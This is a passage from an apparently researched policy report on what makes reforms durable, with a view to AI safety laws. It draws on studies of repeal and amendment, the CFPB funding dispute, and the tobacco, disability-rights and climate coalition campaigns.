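To last, a reform has to keep its budget and its practical effect as well as its legal force. If a federal AI law got past the 60-vote rule, a later Congress could repeal it, but opponents could also leave it on the books and cut its budget or stop enforcing it. Haselswerdt (2014) points out in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that a programme may end up underfunded or defunded even if nobody repeals it.

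A reform can end without being repealed. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get expert advice on new technology. A new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995, and the office closed. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law but has no staff and produces no reports. A researcher who counted only repeals would conclude that the reform had lasted.

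A law can also lose its effect while keeping its budget. The Federal Election Commission needs the votes of four of its six members to penalise anyone. For much of the 2020 campaign it had fewer than four members, so it couldn't fine anyone, although its staff were still working.

### Small benefits for a lot of people

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields after they became law. He focused on general-interest reforms, which take a privilege from an organised group and spread the benefit thinly over the public. A scandal or a skilful president can get such a reform passed. Afterwards the beneficiaries stop following the issue because each has little at stake, while the losers still have lobbyists and a grievance. Patashnik argues that the reform lasts if it changes the politics around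 it. It has to create new interests, encourage investments that people would lose if it were reversed, and remove or remake the institutions that used to hand out the privileges.

Airline deregulation lasted partly because it abolished the agency that had regulated the industry. Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which cities, and at what fares. Most of the large airlines liked this because it protected them from newcomers. Senator Edward Kennedy, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and free-market economists wanted to end it for different reasons. The Airline Deregulation Act ended the board's control over routes in 1981 and over fares a year later, then closed the board at the end of 1984, so an airline that wanted its protection back had no agency to lobby.

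By that time new airlines such as People Express were flying, and the older ones had spent heavily on hub airports, reservation systems and frequent-flyer schemes. A return to government-assigned routes would have wasted much of that money. Some of the old airlines failed, and the rest no longer wanted the same things. Their workers fared worse under the act. Congress had promised monthly payments to employees who lost their jobs because of deregulation, but never provided the money.

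The Tax Reform Act of 1986 also had an unlikely coalition behind it. President Reagan and other conservatives wanted lower rates, and liberals wanted to stop rich people and large companies from avoiding tax. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, revenue fell so sharply after the 1981 tax cuts that both parties came to accept closing loopholes as a way to raise money. Congress cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 per cent and paid for this by restricting tax shelters and ending many deductions and credits.

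The new tax code had few organised defenders. Ordinary taxpayers gained from lower rates but had little reason to fight one more deduction for someone else. The congressional tax committees kept their power to grant favours, so lobbyists knew whom to ask. Few companies had made investments that depended on the code staying simple. Congress raised the top rate to 31 per cent in 1990 and 39.6 per cent in 1993, and in 1997 it added new credits for children and college costs. Parts of the act lasted, including its main limits on tax shelters, and the top rate has never returned to 50 per cent.

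The comparison supports Patashnik's theory, but there are other explanations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, groups the airline act with similar reforms of railways, trucking, buses and shipping between 1976 and 1984, so economic opinion at the time favored it. Deregulation is also easier to sustain than regulation, because it lasts as long as nobody rebuilds the old agency, while a regulator needs money, staff and a willing director every year.

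An AI safety law needs all of those, and its benefits are unusually hard to see because nobody can point to the catastrophe it prevented. It could still create some new groups with a stake in keeping it. For example, auditors will lose business if Congress repeals a law that requires audits.

### When a law creates its own supporters or enemies

Political scientists call a policy's effect on later politics "policy feedback". Social Security is the standard example of a policy that builds support for itself. Its pensions gave older Americans more money and time for politics, and a reason to defend the programme. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of it into private accounts, but the plan never reached a vote, even though his party controlled both chambers of Congress.

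Feedback can also undermine a reform. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to cover catastrophic medical bills. Large majorities in both parties voted for the law, and AARP, the biggest organisation of older Americans, supported it. But better-off pensioners had to pay a surtax that began before some of the main benefits did, and many of them already had private insurance for the same costs. They protested so fiercely that Congress repealed most of the law the next year. AARP's leaders had backed the law without knowing how many of their members would hate it. Any union president or bishop who signs on to an AI bill runs the same risk.

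These cases are famous because the feedback was so visible. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff looked for it more systematically in research he summarises in *How long do policy changes matter?*. He tracked more than 800 US state policies that voters had passed or rejected in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. The outcome of such a close vote is nearly a matter of chance, so the policies that just failed are a good guide to what would have happened to the others if they had failed too.

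A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies changed people's minds or built up their own support. He thinks they last mainly because people stop paying attention to them afterwards.

This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a few case studies. But Freitas-Groff counted a policy as surviving if some version of it remained in force, so we can learn little from his figures about budgets or enforcement. Policies also lasted less well if they affected many people directly or had drawn a lot of news coverage before the campaign. There were signs that policies politicians can weaken gradually, such as taxes, are less persistent too. AI laws have attracted a lot of attention, and a legislature can easily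 adjust a fine or a revenue threshold, so they may be less likely to last than the average policy he studied.

He also noticed that proposals that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. California followed the same pattern with SB 1047 and the weaker SB 53.

### Which laws does Congress undo?

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked the spending of every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes were in more danger when the party balance in Congress had shifted since their creation. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cited their finding that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of dying or changing form in each of its first ten years, when it is most vulnerable. At that rate, 34 to 40 per cent of programmes would die or change form in their first ten years.

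Federal programmes therefore look less secure than the state policies in Freitas-Groff's research, but the two figures measure different things. Berry and colleagues would count a programme that Congress merged into another as changed, while Freitas-Groff would probably count it as surviving. Federal programmes also need new money regularly, which gives their opponents more chances to challenge them.

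Outright repeal of a major law is rare. For *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead searched newspapers and reference works and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012. In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, they say repeal is most likely when a party has just returned to power after a long time in the minority and its members agree with each other. Their model predicts that when Republicans took over Congress in 1995, an increase of one standard deviation in the party's unity raised the probability of repeal by 208 per cent. This roughly triples the risk, but a law with a 1 per cent risk would still have only about a 3 per cent risk. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, which is consistent with what happened to the 1986 act.

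Amendment is much more common, and research on it is less encouraging for coalition-builders. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws written by diverse political coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. By diversity they mean divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate, so their finding doesn't show that support from both a church and a union makes a law less durable. A unified majority can write the law it wants and protect it from later change, while rivals who compromise may each hope to reopen the deal when they have more votes. An early amendment can also strengthen a law.

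Laws last longer when they are less divisive and less complex, according to a report on the two researchers' later work on Grantome, a database of research grants. A coalition can make a bill less divisive by winning over opponents, but adding a clause for each one makes the bill more complex. The invented liability clause that a union, a church body and a safety group negotiated grew from one sentence to five in this way. Complex and divisive laws were also more likely to end up in court. Some laws have a severability clause, which lets the rest of a law stand if a judge strikes down one part, but these clauses made no difference to how soon a law was challenged.

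Procedure seems to matter too. Michelle Whyman's dissertation, *The roots of legislative durability* (2016), traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable ones tended to have been deliberated at length, usually in several committees, and voted on before the last moments of a session. Durable laws also tended to leave out provisions unrelated to their main subject. On this evidence, AI preemption would be less likely to last if Congress attached it to a defence bill than if Congress passed it as a separate law. Long deliberation may not be the cause, though, because legislators may have more time to deliberate over subjects they already largely agree on.

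### Six defences and their weaknesses

Legislators can write a law to be harder for lobbyists to weaken, even though they can't choose who will control Congress in ten years. The table lists six common methods.

| Feature | How it might help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent funding | Opponents can't starve the agency in the annual budget | Congress can change the formula, and voters have less control over the agency |
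| Fixed duties | Officials have to act even if industry objects | The duty may become outdated, or officials may carry it out slowly and badly |
| Private rights to sue | People outside government can enforce the law when officials won't | Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and judges may limit who can bring them |
| Public reporting | Outsiders can see what companies and regulators are doing | Reports achieve little unless somebody reads them and can act on them |
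| Limits on industry contact | Officials hear less from lobbyists, or must disclose their meetings | Officials lose technical information, and lobbyists can go to legislators instead |
| Scheduled review | Officials have to correct rules that no longer work | Opponents know exactly when to attack |

Some of these features depend on each other. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, and the agency has often been late. The deadline still matters because the act also lets citizens sue the agency when it fails to perform a mandatory duty, and environmental groups have used that right to force reviews.

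California's SB 53 relies mostly on public reporting. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but only the state attorney general can seek the law's fines. If a future attorney general doesn't seek them, companies will risk little beyond bad publicity.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Few American agencies have had stronger legal protection than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders and handles consumers' complaints about them. The law professor Elizabeth Warren proposed such an agency in 2007. After the financial crisis, more than 200 organisations, including unions, civil-rights groups and consumer advocates, campaigned for financial regulation through the coalition Americans for Financial Reform. Most of the banking industry opposed the bureau. To get the votes, its supporters in Congress exempted most car dealers and left the supervision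 of smaller banks to existing regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the bureau, got only three Republican votes in the Senate.

Research on amendment suggests mixed prospects for such a law. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, which should have helped the act last, but it was complex and divisive.

Congress gave the bureau several of the defences in the table. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a cap, so Congress doesn't have to approve its budget each year. It has fixed duties, and it must assess each of its significant rules within five years. State attorneys general can also enforce much of the law. Its director had a five-year term, and the president could remove them only for good cause. Congress gave the bureau little protection from lobbyists, however, because it must consult small businesses before proposing some rules.

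The Supreme Court struck down that last protection in 2020, in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, and the president has since been able to dismiss the director at will. In 2024 the court upheld the funding arrangement by seven votes to two. The bureau's funding was then secure only if its director asked for the money, and a president could now appoint a director who didn't want it.

President Trump dismissed the director in February 2025 and put Russell Vought in charge. The bureau soon dropped several lawsuits against financial companies, including one accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. It also tried to dismiss most of its staff. Consumer groups and the employees' union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the mass firings.

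In July 2025 Congress cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap by nearly half, in the same budget bill from which the Senate had just removed the moratorium on state AI laws. The bureau's funding was protected, but a simple majority could still cut it. Asianet Newsable's *US CFPB Asks $145M From Fed To Carry Out Its Authorities* says the bureau later warned staff that some of them might lose their jobs because of the new limits.

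Vought then stopped asking the Federal Reserve for money. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) explains that the statute lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the Justice Department decided in November 2025 meant profit, not revenue. On that reading, the bureau had nothing to draw on, because the Federal Reserve was then running at a loss. Judge Jackson rejected the theory on 30 December. Sneed's *Judge rebuffs Trump administration's latest attempt to shut down consumer protection watchdog* (2025) reports that the judge relied partly on Vought's prediction in October that the effort to close the bureau would probably succeed within a few months. In January 2026 the bureau asked for 145 million dollars.

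Other judges agreed with Jackson. NCRC's *A Win for Consumers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a California court ordered the bureau to keep asking for the money it needed, in a case brought by community lending groups. NCRC was one of the plaintiffs, and its account treats the decision as a triumph. In September an Oregon court ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia. Legal 500 notes that this was the third district court to reject the theory and the first to find that refusing to request money was also unconstitutional.

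Accounts of the staff dispute differ. Berry (2026) reports in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* that a federal appeals court upheld Jackson's injunction in June and stopped the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes a less final result, in which a district judge would first review a plan to lay off about half of the remaining staff. The two figures may refer to the same plan, measured against different totals. In both accounts, the administration didn't get immediate permission for the layoffs.

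By autumn 2026 the bureau still existed legally and had some of its funding, but it had much less practical effect. Sheppard's *Federal Court Orders CFPB To Continue Requesting Funding Operations Amid Defunding Dispute* (2026), a law firm's summary of Jackson's ruling, had called the timing, scope and intensity of the bureau's enforcement uncertain. Even a judge who orders an agency to request money and keep its staff can't easily make it choose good cases and pursue them well.

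Independent funding alone wouldn't have saved even this much. The bureau also had duties that judges could enforce, and organisations were willing to go to court over them. Consumer groups and unions had campaigned for the bureau in 2010, and groups of the same kind still had lawyers fifteen years later. General administrative law let them challenge the government, so they didn't need a special right to sue under the Dodd-Frank Act. For an AI safety coalition, keeping some money for lawyers after a bill passes may be as useful as another protective clause.

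### What if the rule is wrong?

All these defences protect bad rules as well as good ones. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, so the ban could apply to pesticide residues that posed a negligible risk. Congress didn't exempt those residues until 1996. Freitas-Groff's results suggest such delays are common, because many policies stay in force for reasons that have little to do with what voters now want.

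AI changes much faster than food chemistry. The fixed computing threshold in SB 53 will miss dangerous models if developers find ways to build them with less computing power, and it may cover models that nobody worries about if powerful training runs become cheap and routine.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the law's supporters have to win again each time. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. If opponents had a 20 per cent chance of blocking each renewal, a law that needed renewing every five years would have a 41 per cent chance of surviving four renewals. A temporary law may also be less effective while it lasts, because companies that expect it to end have less reason to invest in compliance.

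Planned revision is safer than a sunset clause. The law stays in force, but officials must review certain parts on a schedule, publish their evidence and propose changes. The old rule applies until a new one replaces it, so opponents don't gain from delay as they do when a law is set to expire. Legislators can put the purpose, the funding and the right to sue in the statute, where they are hard to change, and leave technical thresholds to the review. California's SB 53 partly follows this model by requiring the state's technology department to assess the law's definitions every year and advise the legislature.

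But whoever controls the review can also use it to weaken the law. An official who wanted the law to fail could raise the computing threshold until it covered no company, and present the change as a routine update. A statute can guard against this by letting the agency widen the law's coverage on its own but requiring a legislative vote to narrow it. Companies would reasonably object that if the agency covered too many models by mistake, it would have to wait for legislators to correct the error.

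## What do earlier campaigns show about alliances and lasting reform?

The AI safety laws of 2025 and 2026 are too new to tell whether they will last, but American campaigns over tobacco, disability rights and climate change have longer records. In all three, advocates negotiated with businesses that the law would regulate. Tobacco control groups split over their deal and waited more than a decade for a federal law. Disability groups stayed together and won a strong law, then had to negotiate to restore its protections after the courts narrowed them. Environmental groups reached an agreement with large companies, but the Senate never passed their bill.

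### Should anyone talk to the tobacco companies?

In April 1997 the chief executives of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds met secretly with trial lawyers and state attorneys general at a hotel in Virginia. Dozens of states were suing the companies over the cost of treating smokers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was trying to regulate cigarettes. The only public-health advocate in the room was Matthew Myers, general counsel of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids.

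The negotiators announced a deal in June. The companies would pay about 368 billion dollars over 25 years, accept FDA regulation and give up much of their advertising. Time's *Sorry, Pardner* reported that the deal would settle 40 states' suits and 17 class actions, and that the companies would pay 60 billion dollars in punitive damages. In exchange, the deal would have banned future class actions, limited what an individual could collect and freed the companies from nearly all existing suits, according to Publishers Weekly's *The People vs. Big Tobacco* (1997). Only Congress could take away people's right to sue, so the deal needed a new law.

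Myers called the agreement "the single-most fundamental change in the history of tobacco control". The companies were offering to stop advertising that Congress might not have had the constitutional power to ban, and the agreement would have given the FDA clearer authority than any court case could. But Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large corporations, reports that colleagues had begged him to stay out of the talks. Myers denied that he was representing the public-health movement, and nobody had given him a mandate to do so. He still had some of a representative's influence, because the companies could point to his presence as a sign that the movement consented.

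The movement then split into two coalitions. Myers's organisation, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association were willing to consider a deal if Congress strengthened it. The American Lung Association and the consumer group Public Citizen opposed giving the companies any protection from lawsuits. They thought the companies were negotiating only because of the lawsuits, and they didn't want to trade away victims' rights. The two sides also disagreed about whether the lawsuits would succeed. The companies' offer was a great deal if the lawsuits were going to fail, but the movement could get more by waiting if they were going to succeed.

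### Three votes short

In 1998 Senator John McCain's committee approved a tobacco bill by 19 votes to 1, and President Clinton supported it. The bill was tougher than the settlement. It would have raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by $1.10 and allowed class actions, leaving the companies with only a yearly cap on damages as legal protection. The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements that called the bill a tax on working people. In May the Senate voted to remove the cap. On 17 June the bill got 57 votes, three fewer than it needed to overcome a filibuster.

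Michael Pertschuk had chaired the Federal Trade Commission and then trained activists for many years. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, his *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) argues that industry lobbying undermined the bill, but that the tobacco control movement's own leaders dealt the "killing blows". He thought they had "conflicting visions of the Good", a phrase quoted in Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001). Myers saw the good as a law that would soon reduce smoking, while his opponents saw it as justice for people the companies had harmed.

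Pertschuk knew all the leading advocates, Myers best, so he had unusual access but was not a neutral judge. His explanation is plausible because the margin was small. It is less clear that a united movement would have found three more votes, since most of the senators who voted no were Republicans and many of them objected to the tax. The opponents of immunity had also improved the bill, and each improvement gave the companies less reason to accept it. By June the bill contained almost nothing for the industry, and its supporters lacked the votes to pass it over the industry's objections.

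That November, 46 states settled without Congress. They accepted $206 billion over 25 years and some limits on advertising, but the FDA gained no new power. The political scientist Martha Derthick argued in *Up in Smoke* that such settlements push democratic politics aside, according to the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank. Attorneys general and companies had in effect made national policy, and the states then spent most of the money on things other than preventing smoking. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco under existing law.

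Congress gave it that authority in June 2009, through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The FDA can regulate what cigarettes contain and how companies sell them, though it can't ban cigarettes or require zero nicotine. Philip Morris supported the bill after negotiating with Myers's organisation. Its competitors complained that limits on advertising would protect the market leader. If so, Philip Morris stood to profit from the regulation, as Yandle's bootleggers did from theirs.

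The 2009 law gave the companies no immunity from lawsuits. The people who refused the 1997 terms therefore have a strong case on immunity, because the movement eventually got federal regulation without the concession Myers had been willing to consider. But the law came eleven years after the McCain bill died, and smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. Nobody knows how many of those deaths the earlier bill would have prevented.

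The 2009 law has lasted, partly because fees from manufacturers pay for its enforcement, but its practical effect has been uneven. Company lawsuits delayed graphic warnings on cigarette packs for more than a decade. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 but never finalized it, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

### Keeping the industry out

Governments that join the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, accept something close to the view of Myers's critics. Article 5.3 obliges them to protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and then openly. Dela Rosa (2025) mentions both the article and the guidelines in *Integrating Tobacco Industry Monitoring into National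 Tobacco Control Monitoring*.

Many governments don't follow this advice. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) scores 100 countries, with higher scores meaning more interference. Of the 90 countries with an earlier score, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same. Only nine countries have written Article 5.3 into their national tobacco laws, although others have codes or circulars for officials.

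Legislators seem particularly open to tobacco industry influence. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying standardised cigarette packs by three years, and the anti-corruption commission released documents showing that the members had copied lobbyists' justifications into the bill's explanatory notes. Uganda has Article 5.3 in its national law, but in April 2025 a parliamentary committee invited British American Tobacco's local company and its allies to advise on tobacco taxes. Uganda still has one of the dozen best scores in the index, which suggests that standards elsewhere are low.

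A country can also lose a good record quickly. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd in two years. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* attributes the fall largely to the repeal of the country's smoke-free generation law, tax cuts that benefited Philip Morris, and staff moving between politics and lobbying. BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025) notes that the best performers, including Brunei, Botswana and Finland, differ greatly in wealth and region, and concludes that governments need political will, though New Zealand's experience suggests that political will may not outlast an election.

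The index has weaknesses as evidence. Anti-tobacco campaign groups score their own countries using public information, so a government that publishes its meetings gives them more to criticise. The index also measures industry interference rather than smoking. The three worst scores belong to the Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States, none of which has ratified the treaty. That could mean Article 5.3 works, or that countries with a powerful tobacco industry avoid ratifying the treaty. Japan, whose government owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, ratified it but has the fifth-worst score.

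### One law for every disability

Disability groups had easier opponents than tobacco campaigners did, since most employers didn't need to discriminate to stay in business. But the groups represented people with very different conditions, so opponents could offer to protect some of them and not others.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 banned discrimination in employment, public services and businesses open to the public. Feldblum, Barry and Benfer (2008), in *The ADA Amendments Act of 2008*, describe how thirty to forty advocates worked on the ADA through a task force of the Consortium for Citizens with Disabilities. They divided the work among a chief strategist, lobbyists, lawyers, grassroots organisers and press staff. Senate staff consulted them while writing the bill, and two months of talks with Republican senators and the White House produced a compromise the evening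 before the committee voted. The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to 8.

The hardest test of the groups' unity came in May 1990, when the House voted 199 to 187 for Representative Jim Chapman's amendment, which would have let employers move workers with contagious diseases out of food-handling jobs. The amendment targeted people with HIV, although HIV doesn't spread through food. Restaurants wanted it, and dropping it put the whole bill at risk.

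Disability organisations refused to accept the exclusion, including many whose members had no connection with HIV. They saw that if Congress could exclude one unpopular condition because customers were afraid of it, epilepsy or mental illness might be next. Congress eventually instructed health officials to list the diseases that food can transmit, and HIV was not on the list. Both chambers passed the final text by large majorities.

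The solidarity had limits. The ADA doesn't protect people from discrimination based on current illegal drug use, and Congress also excluded several conditions, including compulsive gambling, kleptomania and what the law calls transsexualism. People with these conditions had few defenders in the coalition or in Congress.

### Not disabled enough

Congress never repealed any of the ADA's main protections, but the courts ruled that many people did not qualify for them. The law defined a disability as an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. Its drafters took this wording from a 1973 law because judges had read it broadly for fifteen years and a new definition seemed politically risky.

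In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that judges must take account of medicines and devices when deciding whether someone has a disability. This meant that people could lose a job because of a condition and then be unable to sue because they managed it well. Stephen Orr, a pharmacist with diabetes, lost his job at Wal-Mart because he needed an uninterrupted half-hour lunch break. Wal-Mart argued that he controlled his diabetes so well that he wasn't disabled, and the courts agreed. A railway dismissed Ruth Eckhaus because it couldn't be sure she would remember her hearing aid, and a court then held that she wasn't disabled enough to sue because she had the hearing aid.

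In 2002 the Supreme Court again made it harder to prove a disability. It ruled that a Toyota worker with painful hands, arms and shoulders had to show that her condition prevented or severely restricted activities central to daily life, and noted that she could brush her teeth. By 2006 employers were winning 97 per cent of the employment decisions that resolved an ADA claim. That figure leaves out settled cases, so it probably exaggerates how rarely workers got anything.

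The disability advocates may have been wrong to rely on earlier judges' reading of a vague phrase. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wrote complicated rules about the definition, they were uneasy but expected the old case law to protect them. Feldblum and colleagues admit how wrong that expectation was. They are lawyers who worked for the disability side, and an employer's lawyer would say that the court had only applied the words Congress chose.

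### Thirteen weeks with the Chamber of Commerce

After the 1999 rulings, groups for people with epilepsy, diabetes and multiple sclerosis began meeting to discuss a response. Most of the wider coalition thought reopening the law was too dangerous because Congress might weaken it further, so they concentrated on state laws and public education until the political situation improved.

The outlook for a bill improved in 2006, when Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican committee chairman, offered to sponsor one. His wife Cheryl was on the board of the American Association of People with Disabilities. A year later he and the Democratic leader Steny Hoyer introduced a version that would have covered any physical or mental impairment. The bill eventually had about 250 co-sponsors, more than half the House.

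The number of co-sponsors alarmed business lobbyists, who thought employees with trivial complaints would demand special arrangements. The Bush administration opposed the bill too. Hoyer and Sensenbrenner pressed the two sides to negotiate, and in February 2008 five disability organisations met with four business associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. At the first session, both sides signed an agreement to defend any deal they reached when it went before Congress, and to accept no changes without the other's consent.

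This made the kind of betrayal that breaks up coalitions much harder. The negotiators had also dealt with each other before. Randy Johnson, the Chamber's chief lobbyist, had negotiated the original ADA eighteen years earlier as a Republican congressional aide, and Chai Feldblum had been one of the disability side's lawyers. They reached a compromise on 15 May, after thirteen weeks of meetings and long consultations with their own members.

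The disability side gave up on covering every impairment. In return, business accepted that judges should ignore the effects of medicines and devices, apart from ordinary glasses and contact lenses. People whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled would be able to prove their case more easily, but the employer wouldn't have to adapt the job for them. The House passed the bill 402 to 17 in June. The Leadership Conference on Civil Rights' *Employers and Disability Advocates Push for Amendments to Landmark Americans with Disabilities* (2008) records that the Chamber's president joined disability and civil-rights leaders that month to launch an alliance supporting the bill.

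The Senate amended the bill and passed it by unanimous consent. President George W. Bush then signed the bill, which repaired a law his father had signed. Ogletree Deakins (2008), a law firm that represents employers, warned that the wider definition could bring more lawsuits.

The repair seems to have worked, at least partly. The law professor Stephen Befort later compared court decisions under the old and new texts. Under the new text, judges rejected fewer claims by finding that the worker wasn't disabled, but more by finding that the worker wasn't qualified for the job. A person with diabetes is now much more likely to have a court consider whether the employer discriminated, but may still lose.

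### A partnership of companies and environmental groups

The climate campaign started with more money and more corporate support than the disability groups had. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership, or USCAP, brought together the heads of more than two dozen companies and several large environmental organisations, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government sets a limit on total emissions that falls over time, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them. A company that can cut emissions cheaply can then sell permits to one that can't.

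In 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund's president, Fred Krupp, had worked with a Republican White House on a similar system for the pollution that causes acid rain. That system cut emissions more than expected and cost less than expected. USCAP's members hoped that corporate support would again bring Republican votes, which they needed because Democrats from coal and oil states were likely to vote no.

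USCAP published its detailed plan in January 2009, and in June the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. It would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. In the Senate, one compromise after another collapsed. Harry Reid, the majority leader, gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote, because no version had any prospect of getting close to 60 supporters.

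### Skocpol's explanation

In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Skocpol (2013) argues that USCAP was a deal among insiders that lacked organised support across the country. She compares it with the campaign for Obama's health reform, which passed in March 2010 under the same president and Congress.

Health Care for America Now was a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations that worked in dozens of states. Most of its $47 million came from one foundation. Its members agreed on detailed principles and lobbied their own representatives. They wanted a public insurance plan and didn't get it, but they kept pushing for the final health reform bill. Their campaign gave the bill organised support to the left of the negotiators and reminded nervous Democrats that people in their districts wanted it to pass.

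Climate groups spent more. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had about 80 to 100 million dollars a year. But much of the campaign's money went on advertisements with general messages about clean energy and jobs, while the specialists in USCAP worked out the bill. In May 2009 only 24 per cent of people in one poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents' claim that the bill would cost families up to 3,100 dollars a year was much easier to understand.

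Skocpol also thinks USCAP's bargain was lopsided. A company could help write the bill through USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups needed a bill and had promised to support the agreed terms, so they repeatedly made concessions on free permits for polluters. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010. USCAP had no equivalent of the 2008 disability agreement, in which both sides promised to defend the result.

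Skocpol's comparison is useful but doesn't show how much the health coalition contributed. Washington insiders whom she and a colleague interviewed about the health law dismissed the coalition's efforts. Skocpol believes they underestimated it, and she may be right, but nobody can test whether the vote would have gone the same way without it. The Rockefeller Family Fund, whose director took part in the debate about climate strategy, commissioned her report.

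### Was it the recession, the Senate or the Republicans?

Many environmentalists blamed the recession, which made voters more worried about jobs and energy prices. Skocpol replies that health reform passed during the same recession. So the recession didn't make large reforms impossible, but it may still have hurt a bill that would raise the price of electricity more than one that subsidised insurance.

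Senate rules offer a simpler explanation. David Roberts argued in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* that without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising USCAP's strategy. An earlier climate bill partly supports him. It got 48 votes in 2008, and its backers believed that six absent senators would also have supported it. Those 54 votes would have been a majority, but not the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. But some of the votes came from Republicans, none of whom would support a bill by 2010.

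Skocpol puts much of the blame on the Republican Party's move to the right. She told WGBH's *Will the Grass Be Greener in Obama's Second Term* (2013) that as early as 2006 the party had a plan to discourage its politicians from compromising on cap and trade. USCAP's members failed to notice that business leaders could no longer deliver Republican votes. This explains very well why their strategy failed, but it also makes it less certain that a broader coalition would have succeeded. Local groups might have held more Democrats together, but they would have struggled to persuade Republicans who feared a Tea Party primary challenge, a problem that didn't stop health reform because it needed no Republican votes in the end.

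The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap-and-Trade Post-Mortems Overlook Fatal Flaw of Hide-the-Price* (2013) blames the bill's own attempt to conceal that energy would cost more. The centre campaigns for an open carbon tax, so one would expect this diagnosis from it. Skocpol also liked a rival bill by Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins, which would have sold the permits and returned most of the money to citizens. Regular payments might have given the public a reason to defend the law, although no such bill came close to passing.

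Congress passed a large climate law in 2022, using a budget procedure that required only a simple majority. The law relied on subsidies instead of a cap on emissions, and no Republican voted for it. In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits, even though the factories built with their help were often in Republican districts.

### The three campaigns compared

| | Tobacco | Disability | Climate |
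|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Health groups, attorneys general and trial lawyers, but the health groups were divided | Groups for many disabilities, with civil-rights allies and, in 2008, employers' associations | Large companies and national environmental groups, with few local organisations |
| Trust | Low, because many advocates rejected the secret talks | High within the coalition; a signed agreement bound it and the employers in 2008 | Uneven, because companies could also lobby against the bill |
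| Outside pressure | Lawsuits, until the states settled | A grassroots campaign and about 250 House co-sponsors | Mostly advertising, and weaker than the opposition's campaign |
| Institutional design | FDA authority since 2009, paid for by industry fees | A right to sue, but a vague definition until 2008 | A cap that would have tightened over time |
| Survival | The 1998 bill died; the 2009 law survives with slow enforcement | In force since 1990, though much weaker between 1999 and 2008 | The cap never became law; later subsidies passed and Congress cut them back |

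The table suggests that a bargain with business works better when advocates already have some power of their own. In 2008 a majority of the House supported the disability groups' own bill, so employers had a reason to compromise. USCAP's environmental groups had no comparable alternative to a deal. Tobacco campaigners had the lawsuits, but disagreed about whether to give them up in a deal.

Three cases can't establish this as a rule. Even if each of the five features in the table were only strong or weak, there would be 32 combinations, and these campaigns cover at most three. The features also occurred together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Disability groups may have succeeded in 2008 because they trusted each other, had many co-sponsors, or were asking Congress to restore protection it thought it had already granted.

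The choice of cases is also a problem. These campaigns are famous, and people who took part or cared about the outcome wrote much of their history. A better test would start with a list of attempted bargains between advocates and business, including forgotten ones, and check whether those with strong outside support succeeded more often.

### Faster than tobacco, and harder to see into

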